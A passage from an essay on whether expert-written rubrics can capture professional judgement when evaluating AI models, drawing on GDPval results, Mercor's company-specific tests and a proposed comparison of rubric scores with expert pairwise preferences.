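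Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens writing rubrics to designing a bar exam for human lawyers. The comparison fits both positions, since an exam can keep out people who don't know the law, but a firm wouldn't choose its partners by their marks alone.

GDPval's limits also support the case for tacit judgement. Patwardhan and colleagues exclude tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge or communication with other people, and their requests spell out almost everything the expert would need. When they cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out where to find data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble inferring the context. Foody similarly argues that a model has no access to a company's own policies and standards. Mercor's answer is to build tests from each company's actual work. Recreating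 even part of that context takes a lot of writing, as the invented mining firm shows.

Developers can combine the two approaches by having experts compare pieces of work and then write down why they preferred one. Mahmoud and colleagues cite research that draws new criteria from pairwise comparisons during training. Criteria updated this way would keep up with what models produce, but experts would have to keep reading the answers, an expense that rubrics were meant to avoid.

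GDPval could also help measure how much the rubrics leave out. Researchers could take pairs of pieces that experts have already compared, score each piece by its rubric, and count how often the expert's choice scores higher. A second expert makes the same choice about 71% of the time. If the rubric scores matched the expert's choice as often, the criteria would capture most of what experts agree on in these tasks. If they matched it much less often, the experts' written reasons would show what was missing.
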